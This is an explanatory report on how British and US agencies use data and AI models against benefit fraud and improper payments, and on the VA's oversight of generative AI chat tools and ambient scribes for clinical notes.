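| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The evidence is clearest for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often as it referred people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct little more than half as often. DWP advises caution with the figure of 49 for people over 65, who made up only 0.1% of the requests. Few people of that age can get Universal Credit.

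Flags on non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as flags on UK nationals, but the model held up honest requests from non-UK nationals at a much higher rate. Suppose it flags 1,000 of every 100,000 requests from UK nationals and is right about 200 of them. Using DWP's ratios, it would flag 2,270 of every 100,000 requests from non-UK nationals and be right about 440. It would therefore hold up 800 honest requests from UK nationals and about 1,830 from non-UK nationals.

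Whether that is justified depends on whether fraud is more common in requests made in the name of non-UK nationals. The reviews of flagged requests cannot show this, because the model selected those requests. DWP could find out by randomly checking enough requests from both groups. DWP also warns that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraud recorded under a foreign nationality may not have been committed by a foreign national.

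In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that it had seen confidential DWP data and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the disparity, because the model can still refer foreigners more often if they differ from other claimants in the details it does receive. DWP describes these inputs only as "claim characteristics".

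DWP considered an outcome good if the two ratios moved in the same direction. It therefore judged that the model worked well for couples, whom it referred slightly less often than single claimants, even though couples' referrals were only a quarter as likely to be right. If 20% of single people's referrals were right, about 5% of couples' referrals would be. DWP treated a better ratio, 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65, as a problem. The model also passed the test for people who reported an illness, though their referrals were right about half as often as other people's. Because the test considers only the direction of the ratios, it can miss a large number of pointless checks.

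Missing data also limited what DWP could test. Claimants can skip the questions about ethnicity, disability and other protected characteristics, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered them to meet DWP's minimum of 70%. DWP could therefore analyze only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". However, DWP could fill this gap in its records by surveying a sample of flagged claimants, without changing the model.

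DWP considers the concern of discrimination minimal because a person makes every decision and the checks cause little delay. Half of the flagged claimants who were eventually paid had their money within a day of asking, while requests that no fraud control flagged were typically paid the same day. But a median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and these claimants had asked for the money because they could not wait. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In July 2026 it wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September. The ratios in the table are from before the retraining.

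### What the model saved

DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million from 2022–23 to 2024–25. In a letter to MPs in December 2025, the department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, put the direct saving at under £5 million, from about 7,000 requests for advances that staff refused after the model flagged them. A saving of £4.4 million works out at about £630 per refusal, close to the average advance of roughly £570. The estimate is therefore plausible as the total value of the refused advances, but it may be too high if some of those people asked again and were paid.

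The cost of the model is unknown. DWP told the National Audit Office that it could not separate the cost from its wider spending on data analytics, for which the government had earmarked £73 million over the same three years. That budget also pays for other work, so treating all of it as the model's cost would be an overstatement. If one flag in five is right, staff have to review five requests to save one average advance of about £570. Each review must therefore cost less than about £115 to pay for itself, before counting the cost of building the model.

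Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small saving "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". DWP replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision. Schofield argued that DWP's improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. DWP's estimate of annual fraud on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25.

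Those two ranges overlap between £20 million and £60 million, so they are weak evidence that fraud fell and even weaker evidence that the model caused the drop. According to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), DWP has no formal program of random checks for measuring fraud on advances. A larger program would also improve the model's labels, so the lack of one makes it harder both to train the model and to judge whether it works.

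### Reviews of existing claims

DWP finds far more money through its Targeted Case Review, in which staff review Universal Credit claims that are already being paid. The department selects some claims at random and the rest with simple rules that look for signs of error. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and DWP may suspend their benefit if the evidence does not arrive. By March 2025, staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims at a cost of about £358 million, saving an estimated £581 million.

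In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were wrong, compared with the 24% that DWP had expected. The other 80%, roughly 740,000 claims, were correct, so those claimants were reviewed unnecessarily. In the random sample that DWP uses for its fraud statistics, 24% of claims were wrong, so the targeted reviews appeared to find errors less often than random selection would.

DWP told the auditors that the two figures are not comparable, because its statisticians count any error of 10p or more while reviewers look for larger ones. In its October 2024 equality analysis, DWP calculated that targeting raised the share of claims with errors by about 12 percentage points. Both results could be true if random checks under the reviewers' standard find fewer errors than the statisticians do. The different standards could also cause problems for anyone training a model on these records, since a claim that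 is 50p out could be labeled as wrong in one set and correct in the other.

DWP has been developing more models since 2022–23. Three look for undeclared savings, partners and self-employment earnings, and a fourth is intended to help DWP find and correct errors in Universal Credit claims. The advances model was still the only one in use at scale in July 2025. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. If the department trains it on past reviews, most of the labels will come from claims the simple rules selected. The claims DWP reviewed at random will be especially valuable for training because they are the only ones the rules did not choose.

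There is still little information about the models' results. In October 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker before payment rather than to fraud investigators. But the minister gave no figures for those referrals.

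### The records underneath

The advances model depends less on old government databases than one might expect. It uses data from the Universal Credit system, which is modern by DWP's standards, and much of that data has just been entered by the claimant. The model's main weaknesses are its labels and the false details that fraudsters enter, and repairing legacy systems would fix neither.

Elsewhere in DWP, old and separate systems cause errors directly. Staff still process some benefits on paper or on outdated software, and they cannot see all of the department's information about a person in one place. In 2024–25, DWP overpaid an estimated £73 million because it did not account for income from other benefits. At one service center, the National Audit Office saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match a claimant's records. DWP is building a single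 view of each person's records, but the wider modernization program runs until 2032–33.

Better matching of existing records would help reduce overpayments linked to income from other benefits. It would do less about the largest causes of overpayment in Universal Credit: undeclared earnings (£1.6 billion in 2024–25), undeclared partners (£1.2 billion) and undeclared savings (£0.9 billion). Departments may have no record of these facts, in which case a model would have to infer them from indirect signs.

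Getting new data may therefore be worth more than building a more sophisticated model. A 2025 law lets DWP require banks to provide information that helps it check entitlement to certain benefits. DWP estimated the net benefit to society at £2 billion over ten years, or about £200 million a year, while the advances model saves about £1.5 million a year. The comparison is only a rough guide because the bank figure is a forecast and covers a much larger pool of spending. Bank data can also be wrong or misread, and a mistaken match could affect people who have done nothing unusual.

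DWP told the auditors that Denmark has around 100 machine-learning models to tackle fraud, and that this is possible only because its government systems can exchange data and follow common standards. By DWP's account, the Danish government spent three to four years making its data accurate before building the models, and put named owners in charge of the data in each service area. Having 100 models does not show that they work well, but Denmark's approach is notable because Britain is trying to improve its records and build models at the same time.

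The same problems affect other departments. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) drew on 24 counter-fraud teams and found that inconsistent data formats, trouble sharing data and not knowing which datasets exist all held back their work. Of the 14 example tools it examined from public bodies, 11 looked for wrong payments after the money had gone and only two were purely preventive. The advances model is unusual because it checks requests before DWP pays.

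In its 2025 report on AI in government, the Public Accounts Committee reported that 28% of central government systems counted as legacy in 2024. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described outdated and insecure systems as common across the public sector in *Rewiring the state*, and found no clear plan for the government's digital ambitions.

The government responded in October 2026 by promising an action plan by the end of the year for a taskforce on modernizing old systems. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government would not name the departments that had yet to adopt basic data hygiene practices. It also could not publish annual figures for departments' spending on digital projects because its financial systems do not allow it.

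## Improper payments and death records in the United States

Like DWP in Britain, US agencies estimate improper payments in many programs by checking a sample, but some large programs publish no estimate. Until December 2023, the Treasury screened payments against an incomplete list of deaths. GAO has reported on both gaps, and in January 2026 it told a House subcommittee how far AI could help.

### Two estimates that measure different things

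Agencies' estimates of improper payments must include payments they cannot show to be correct, for example because a document is missing. GAO's *Improper Payments*, published in April 2026, put the total for fiscal year 2025 at about $186 billion. Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, accounted for $37 billion.

GAO estimated fraud separately. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) put the government's losses at between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

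| | Improper payments | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Wrong payments, including honest mistakes, and payments without adequate documents | Willful misrepresentation, whether or not anyone detected it |
| Coverage | 64 programs at 15 agencies | All direct federal spending |
| Method | Agencies review documents for a statistical sample of payments | GAO ran a simulation based on case data and assumptions |
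| Period | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2018–2022 |

GAO started with case data from the inspectors general of 12 agencies, which together make about 90% of federal spending commitments. It separated fraud confirmed by a court or another formal process from potential fraud that officials had detected but not proved. No data exist on undetected fraud, so GAO inferred its size from the detected cases and earlier studies. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain quantities. Ninety percent of the results fell within the published range, about 3% to 7% of spending commitments.

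Better counts of known cases would not remove the uncertainty about hidden ones. If investigators know of $1 billion in fraud and the hidden amount is one to five times as large, the total is between $2 billion and $6 billion.

GAO found its range broadly in line with other estimates, including 0.5% to 5% from the British government's fraud authority and 6.4% from the University of Portsmouth. But GAO had also used earlier studies to set some of its assumptions, so the agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would provide. The White House's Office of Management and Budget called the estimate unrealistic and questioned the use of a simulation when GAO had reported that the data were limited. GAO replied that it needed an estimate because direct measures of fraud were incomplete, and it acknowledged that the true figure could lie outside the range.

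The fraud figure can be larger than the improper-payment figure, even though every fraudulent payment is improper. This is because the fraud figure covers programs that report no improper payments, and because the reviews behind the improper-payment figures can miss fraud. Reviewers check whether the right documents are on file, but the reviews are not designed to spot forged ones.

### What GAO expects of AI

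In his subcommittee testimony, *Fraud and Improper Payments*, GAO chief scientist Sterling Thomas described patterns that advanced data tools can find across many files. Organized fraudsters may submit thousands of benefit applications within a short period or reuse personal details across many of them. They may also bill Medicare, the health program mainly for older people, for treatment that is implausible given its supposed time or place.

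Thomas mainly warned that if wrong labels in training data cause too many false results, staff could spend more time finding the model's mistakes than the model saves them. Agencies therefore need verified data and people who check the results, as GAO's AI Accountability Framework also recommends. Thomas based the testimony on GAO's work since 2015 and did not report a trial of a fraud model, so it includes no measurement of the damage bad labels do.

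The reviews behind the improper-payment estimates are a flawed source of training labels. They start from a statistical sample, so they largely avoid the selective labels problem that affects DWP's model. But a reviewer may mark a payment as improper because an honest family's payslip is missing, or as proper because a forged payslip looks genuine. A model trained on those labels would learn to find missing paperwork and to treat a good forgery as a sign of an honest claim. GAO did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from GAO's description of the reviews.

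### Programs without an estimate

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which helps poor families through state-run programs, spent about $16.5 billion in fiscal year 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services considers the program susceptible to significant improper payments but publishes no estimate of them, saying the law does not let it require the necessary data from states. GAO asked Congress in April 2022 to consider changing the law, but Congress had not changed it by April 2026.

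A federal model that looked for suspicious TANF payments would probably lack the same data. It would also have no national sample of checked payments to learn from, and nobody could tell how much it missed. Suppose the model stopped $100 million in improper payments in a year. That would be about 12% of the total if 5% of TANF spending, or $825 million, were improper, but only 4% if 15%, or about $2.5 billion, were improper.

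GAO's fraud estimate cannot fill this gap. It includes TANF in principle, but it leaves out state-level fraud that federal authorities have not investigated, and GAO warns against applying its percentages to a single program.

Large problems can go unnoticed when a program has no estimate of its improper payments. The Shuttered Venue Operators Grant, which supported theaters and other venues during the pandemic, lacked a required estimate for fiscal year 2024. When the Small Business Administration published one the next year, it classified 68.9% of payments, or $10.1 billion, as improper, a category that includes payments it could not verify. That was the highest rate of any program.

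Gaps in reporting also distort the trend. Reported improper payments rose by $24 billion in fiscal year 2025, but about $16 billion of the increase came from four programs that had no separate estimate the year before. Anyone who judged a new fraud model by the government-wide total would have mistaken this new reporting for a rise in errors.

### How a death reaches the Treasury

Do Not Pay, a Treasury service, checks the people and companies that agencies plan to pay against several databases, including lists of dead people and debarred contractors. Its best source on deaths is the Social Security Administration's (SSA) full Death Master File. Funeral directors and medical staff record a death in a state's electronic system, which checks the Social Security number with SSA before the state reports the death.

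Before December 2023, Do Not Pay had only the public version of SSA's death file, which leaves out the states' records. SSA said the law did not let it share the rest. In 2023 the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (2023), a group of federal watchdogs, ran the Social Security numbers of 20,404 people SSA had confirmed were dead through Do Not Pay, which found a date of death for 15,307 of them, or 75%. The committee had selected these numbers for a fraud alert, so the share could differ for other groups.

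An incomplete list of deaths would give a fraud model wrong inputs and wrong labels, because many past payments to dead people would be labeled as proper. Training on more payments would not help, because the public death file excludes an entire source of records.

Congress gave Do Not Pay access to Social Security's full death file for a three-year pilot that began in December 2023. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports that the Treasury calculated that the pilot's first year helped prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in improper payments at a cost of $4.6 million. Death matches rose by 174% while searches rose by about 10%, so a search was roughly 2.5 times as likely to return a death match.

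Thomas urged Congress to make the access permanent, and Congress passed a law doing so that month. President Trump signed it on February 10, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *With Rising Concerns Over Fraud, Taxpayer Protection Legislation to Halt Improper Payments* (2026). The law takes effect on December 27, 2026, when the pilot ends.

The law makes the sharing permanent, but it does not guarantee the supply of records. The states own their death data and sell them to SSA under contracts that run until December 2028 at the latest. SSA paid the states $23.8 million in 2024, up from $8.8 million in 2023. It pays $9.08 for a record that arrives within six working days of the death and $1.87 for one that takes more than 120. GAO found that SSA had agreed to these prices without getting the information on states' costs that the law requires.

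The full file can also be wrong. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2020) concluded that SSA's procedures did not ensure accurate, complete or timely death data in either version. A missing death lets an improper payment through, and a false entry can cut off payments to someone who is alive. By March 2025, 78 federal agencies and other bodies could check the full file through Do Not Pay, so even without AI, a single false entry could affect payments from several of them. The new law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-77* (2026), requires clear and convincing evidence before SSA records a death.

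In July 2026, the U.S. Treasury Department announced in *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* that it had screened more than 885 million payments, flagged about 4,900 worth $99 million, and sent those back to the agencies for review. The announcement does not give the number of flagged payees who turned out to be alive. If the screening wrongly matched one payment in a million, it would produce about 885 false matches, or about 18% of the flags.

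### What agencies can do without AI

Death matching needs no machine learning, and it works for health programs as well as pensions. In preliminary work, GAO compared people who received the tax credit for private health insurance for 2023 with SSA's death data and found that more than 58,000 of them, about 0.4%, were listed as dead. The 7,000 cases in which the recorded death came before enrollment are the most suspicious, since many of the others may have enrolled honestly and died later.

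Simple rules can also find large amounts of improper spending. After a GAO recommendation, the Small Business Administration screened every pandemic Paycheck Protection Program loan made before September 2020 for warning signs. It identified $4.7 billion in loans that had gone to ineligible borrowers or been used for unauthorized purposes. *Statement of Renata Miskell* (Miskell, 2026), the Treasury's testimony at the same hearing, reports that a data-matching system that looks for people claiming benefits in more than one state identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025. In November 2025 the system added death checks for 19 states.

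Only 4% of federal programs had completed the legal steps for access to all of Do Not Pay's databases in fiscal year 2024. Miskell blamed legal and administrative barriers and a lack of interest from agencies, and expected all programs to have full use by the end of September 2026. But access may not be enough. Ortiz (2026) notes in an analysis for Congress that some agencies using Do Not Pay report that it does not effectively reduce their improper payments. It may lack the information they need to decide who is eligible.

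Deaths account for a small share of improper payments. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *Treasury Prevents $99 Million to Deceased Recipients Through Do Not Pay*, put death-related overpayments at $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. They attributed $80.2 billion to people's finances, $68.9 billion to employment and $31.6 billion to identity. These three categories probably overlap, because they add up to more than all the improper payments agencies reported that year, but each is still much larger than the death-related amount.

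The Congressional Research Service linked $765.8 billion in overpayments from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 to problems with data access. Agencies that fail to use data they could get need to run the check. Where a law blocks access or the data do not exist, Congress needs to act. A model that infers a missing fact is most useful when no record exists, but its guesses are also hardest to verify then.

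The Treasury has asked for new laws that would let Do Not Pay use more data, including the national directory of newly hired workers. For tax records, it proposes that the system return only a yes or no to questions such as whether a person's income was below a certain amount. In June 2026, the House passed three bills to strengthen Do Not Pay, but according to Boccia and Turman, the main one no longer provided access to tax returns and the new-hire directory.

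### Check fraud

The Treasury has had more success with machine learning on a narrower problem, fraud involving its own checks. It began using it for this at the start of fiscal year 2023, and its *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* reported that more than $375 million was recovered that year. The system looks for suspicious checks in near real time, so the department can reclaim the money from banks sooner.

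The Treasury has not published how the model works, but good data probably help it. The department is the government's central paying office, so it should have the payee and amount of each check it issues recorded in one format. A fraud model for TANF would have to combine files from many states. Rightful payees may also report altered or stolen checks quickly, which would give the model better labels than a caseworker's suspicion.

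Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) reported that machine learning on checks brought in $1 billion in fiscal year 2024. The Treasury's total for that year, more than $4 billion, also included $2.5 billion from identifying high-risk transactions, $500 million from risk-based screening and $180 million from changes to payment schedules. The department gave few details of these other methods. Miskell put check fraud prevented and recovered at more than $1.9 billion for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined, so the 2025 figure was probably around $0.9 billion, about the same as in 2024.

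Those totals measure money stopped or recovered. They do not show how much check fraud the model missed, how many legitimate checks it flagged or how much the Treasury would have recovered with its old process. Check fraud had risen by 385% nationwide since the pandemic, so recoveries might have grown even without a better model.

The results also don't measure whether the payees were entitled to the money. If a state approves benefits for someone who has hidden a job, the Treasury's check will be genuine and the named payee will cash it, so even a perfect detector of check fraud would not flag the payment.

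## Generative AI in veterans' medical records

Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose health system serves more than 9 million veterans, use AI chat tools to draft medical notes. These notes become part of the patient's record and the next doctor may rely on them, whereas a fraud model flags a payment for somebody to review. The department's inspector general reviewed the chat tools twice in 2026.

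### The two reviews

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. On October 14, 2025, VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began a national review of their clinical use in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics. The office issued an early warning on January 15, 2026, in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA OIG, 2026). It held its last interview on February 2 and published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026).

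The inspectors concluded that VA had given clinicians the tools without safeguards for clinical use, and had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. They based this on policies, internal documents, meeting minutes and interviews with leaders. They did not compare AI-written notes with patients' actual conditions, so the reviews do not show how often the tools made mistakes or whether they harmed any veterans.

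VA could not tell VA OIG how many clinicians used the tools on patients. As a rough sign of interest, VA OIG counted active users of two internal discussion sites about AI over 90 days, and found 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that this figure came from adding the two numbers. That sum would double-count people who visited both sites and miss clinicians who use the tools without visiting either.

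Two employees built an app for sharing prompts, the instructions that users give a chat tool, and it provides better evidence of what clinicians do. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to upload, so the collection shows that they use the tools for clinical notes but not how often.

### From the chart to the chat tool and back

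The clinician selects information from a patient's record, pastes it into the tool and adds a prompt. The tool writes a draft, which the clinician can use when deciding on treatment or copy into the record.

Errors can arise before the tool writes anything. The clinician may leave out an old note that mentions an allergy, or paste in an outdated medication list. The tool may then drop something from the pasted text or add a detail that wasn't in it. The clinician is supposed to catch such errors before signing the note.

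For error rates, VA OIG relied on a May 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which did not use VA data. The study found a rate of 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omissions of relevant sentences. It rated 44% of the inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, but only 17% of the omissions. Major inventions and major omissions were therefore about equally common:

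- 44% of 1.5% = 0.66%
- 17% of 3.5% ≈ 0.60%

If both rates apply to each sentence and the errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has about a 12% chance of containing a major fabrication. The chance of omitting something major from 20 relevant source sentences is about 11%. Roughly 22% of such drafts would have at least one of these errors before a clinician checked them. Models have improved since the study, so the rates are probably lower now.

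Improving the model does less to correct errors that are already in the record. Suppose a doctor stops a veteran's blood thinner in March, but the medication list still shows it. In April, another clinician pastes the list into VA GPT and asks for a summary. The tool writes that the patient takes a blood thinner daily, and the clinician copies the sentence into a note. A pharmacist corrects the list in May. In June, a third clinician pastes the April note into the tool, and the mistake appears in a new summary. The list is now right, but the April note and the June summary still contradict it. If nobody had corrected the list, the June clinician would have found that all three agreed, because the note and the summary both derived from the same wrong entry.

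Clinicians copied old text into new notes long before chat tools existed. Software can find copied passages by their identical wording, but chat tools reword their sources, which makes the origin of a statement harder to trace. A capable model might point out that an outdated list conflicts with a clinical note, but only if the clinician pasted both. VA's reviews did not test how often the tools repeat errors in the records. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in clinical notes.

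### One patient, two record systems

VA has good reason to worry about medication lists. Since 2020, it has been replacing VistA, its record system of more than 30 years, with a commercial system from Oracle Health. Veterans can use any VA hospital, so someone treated at a hospital with the new system may later see a doctor who uses VistA. The two systems share prescriptions and allergies through a database called the Health Data Repository.

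*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA OIG, 2024) describes how this exchange failed. Every drug has a unique number in VA's systems. When a doctor at a hospital with the new system prescribes a drug, the system sends that number to the repository. If a doctor using VistA later prescribes something else, VistA looks up the number and checks for dangerous combinations, duplicates and allergies.

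An error in Oracle Health's code attached the wrong numbers to some prescriptions that went through VA's mail-order pharmacies, which fill about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. The patients received the right drugs, and the new system's entries were correct, but the numbers were corrupted on the way to the repository.

The error began in October 2020, but staff did not discover it until March 31, 2023, when VistA showed a clinician an interaction warning for two drugs that do not interact. The wrong number could just as easily have suppressed a warning about drugs that do, which would have been more dangerous and given nobody a reason to investigate.

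Oracle Health fixed the code within a week, but this did not correct the numbers already in the repository. VHA's pharmacy council withdrew its request for corrected data and waited for the old prescriptions to expire, which would happen by April 2024. In the meantime, the data of about 120,000 patients stayed wrong. About 67,000 of them had received prescriptions at VistA hospitals, and VHA did not know whether any had been harmed.

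While investigating, staff found more faults in the exchange. Discontinued drugs appeared as active, some prescriptions were missing or duplicated, and some allergy warnings failed to appear. VHA could not work out whose records were affected, so it treated as at risk everyone who had a prescription or an allergy recorded at a hospital with the new system:

190,000 with a prescription + 126,000 with an allergy − 68,000 with both ≈ 250,000

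This is the number of people whose data could have been wrong, and far fewer may have had actual errors. Wrong medication data affected the care of at least one patient. The patient had adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of certain vital hormones, and did not get a lifesaving drug on admission to a VistA hospital.

Oracle Health tested whether the data reached the repository, but the test plan VA wrote did not include checking whether the data were accurate when VistA users read them.

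Some errors originated in the new system. Nurses using its "complete" button accidentally removed long-term drugs from patients' medication lists, and clinicians had to find and reorder them. Even if the system had transmitted these lists correctly, every other hospital would have received incomplete ones.

In June 2023, VA warned staff that VistA might show inaccurate medication information for patients who had used both kinds of hospital, and told clinicians to make extra checks by hand. A chat tool given a pasted medication list would not have that warning. Its summary would present doubtful and reliable entries with the same confidence, which could mask errors. The two 2026 reviews do not document such a case, and the wrong drug numbers should have expired before the reviews began.

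### The rollout since 2023

VA halted most of the rollout of its new Oracle health record system in April 2023 and resumed it in April 2026 with four sites in Michigan. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House committee in September, lists nine more sites planned for 2026 and a target of about 170 by 2031. With the six sites that already had the system, this plan would bring VA to 19 of about 170 sites, or 11%, by the end of 2026. Many veterans will have records in both the old and new systems for years. The new system should eventually reduce the number of record exchanges that can go wrong, because the military uses the same one.

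GAO also credited VA with opening new sites without the critical and high-severity faults that had concerned GAO in 2021. But by August 2026, VA had fully implemented only 4 of GAO's 18 recommendations. In 2022, GAO found that clinicians were having trouble with the quality of data VA had moved into the new system, and recommended that VA set measures for the accuracy of those data before installing the system anywhere else. GAO still counts that recommendation as not implemented. VA has also not arranged an independent assessment of how well the system works in hospitals.

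VA OIG had 32 open recommendations in January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). In August, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the VA secretary that several significant ones remained unresolved.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* that the department nevertheless plans to double the pace in 2027, while auditors wait for the calculations behind its $56.5 billion cost estimate. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio (2026) also reported a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk. Her allegation is not an audit finding.

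### Why VA could not trace errors

At the time of the reviews, VA had no way to find every note a chat tool had drafted, correct the errors and warn the doctors treating those patients. It would have needed to do this if, for example, it had discovered that a tool tended to drop allergies from long summaries.

AI-written text carried no tag, so once a clinician had copied a draft into the record, VA could not tell it from text the clinician had typed. VA was in a better position with the wrong drug numbers, because it could at least estimate how many patients had the wrong data. A useful tag would have to identify the tool and the date, and stay attached when a second clinician copied the text into another note.

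VA staff record medical errors and near misses in a safety-reporting database that the department shares with the military and that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The database had no category for AI, and VA OIG found no mention of AI when it searched the database.

That result is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Someone reporting a wrong dose would normally file it as a medication error, and might not know that a chat tool had drafted the note that led to the error. If AI text had contributed to 100 of the reported incidents and each report had a 1% chance of mentioning it, a search would miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

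The leaders who introduced the chat tools did not coordinate with VA's National Center for Patient Safety, whose job includes overseeing safety programs across VA hospitals. The center's AI lead told the inspectors about a single meeting with VHA's digital health office and several attempts to make contact that led to no joint work. In 2025 the center asked the Defense Health Agency, VA's partner in the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed.

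VHA's National AI Institute had only three staff and an informal partnership with the department's chief AI officer. VHA offices and hospitals could develop or buy AI tools without formal approval from either.

### The ambient scribe

VA applied stricter rules to another note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a clinical note. The department classified it as high-impact under a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). That category includes AI that serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on health or safety.

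| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the draft | The conversation during a visit | Whatever the clinician pastes or types |
| Instructions | Built for clinical notes | Each user writes or borrows a prompt |
| Availability | Pilot | Available to staff generally |
| High-impact classification | Yes | No |
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Not required |
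| Monitoring for harmful effects | Required | Not required |

VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and stressed that users were responsible for the results. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text. A stronger argument would have been that a clinician reads and signs every note, so the draft need not be the principal basis for any decision. But VA classified the scribe as high-impact despite the same review. Most of the clinical prompts in the sharing app did the same job as the scribe, so it is hard to justify stricter rules for the scribe alone.

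One leader described VA's policy as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". The OMB memo partly supports this, since it tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risks. The inspectors, who also use Copilot Chat, worked with standardized prompts and checked its output against the source material. Clinicians would have less time for such checks, but VA could at least have tested the most common prompts centrally, which it did not do.

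Stricter governance does not guarantee that AI scribes write good notes. According to Federal Practitioner, a VHA study published in April 2026 compared notes by 11 AI scribes with notes by three people in each of five simulated visits. Six raters scored the human notes higher in all five cases on a 50-point scale. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where people averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3. The scribes did especially badly with background noise and medical masks.

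The comparison may overstate the weakness of today's scribes. The study was part of a VA technology competition, apparently the one launched in 2023, and speech and language models have improved greatly since then. The people writing notes also didn't face the pressure of a real clinic. Contracts prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual companies, so the study does not show how well VA's chosen suppliers performed. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* identifies those suppliers as Abridge and Knowtex.

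The raters scored unedited drafts, whereas clinicians can correct a draft before signing it. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who was not involved in the study, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are by far the most common error. He said they are harder to spot than invented details because the rest of the note still makes sense. The scribe records only what people say aloud, so if a doctor notices a swollen ankle but does not mention it, the draft will leave it out.

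A scribe depends less on old records than the chat tools do, because it drafts mainly from a conversation that has just taken place. A patient who says "I stopped taking that in March" could even expose an error in the medication list, though someone would still have to correct it.

### Evidence of benefit

VA's evidence of benefit is mainly about time saved. Charles Worthington, then VA's AI chief, told lawmakers that all employees had access to a secure generative AI tool and that users said in surveys that it saved them more than two hours a week, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. These are users' own estimates, and they cover all kinds of work. Some of the time saved on writing a note may also be lost when the next clinician has to check it.

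VA's *Transforming care through conversation* reports that AI scribes save an average of two minutes of note-taking per appointment and increase documentation by 17%. These figures appear to come from health organizations outside VA. At that rate, a clinician with 15 appointments a day would save half an hour, but would lose all of it by spending two extra minutes checking each draft.

VA planned to pilot the scribes at 10 facilities and judge them partly on user acceptance and veterans' opinions, according to GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. By September 2026, the department considered the pilots successful and was seeking a contract to gradually expand use of the scribes, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*. Clinicians and patients can judge whether a scribe is convenient, but finding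 omissions requires comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the visits.

### The recommendations and VA's response

VA OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VHA:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should also apply to chat tools in clinical use.
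3. Build monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs and train staff to recognize and report AI-related incidents.

VHA agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed in principle with the first. It set April 2027 as the target date for all three, about 15 months after the inspectors' early warning. It promised guidance on performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, continued monitoring and training.

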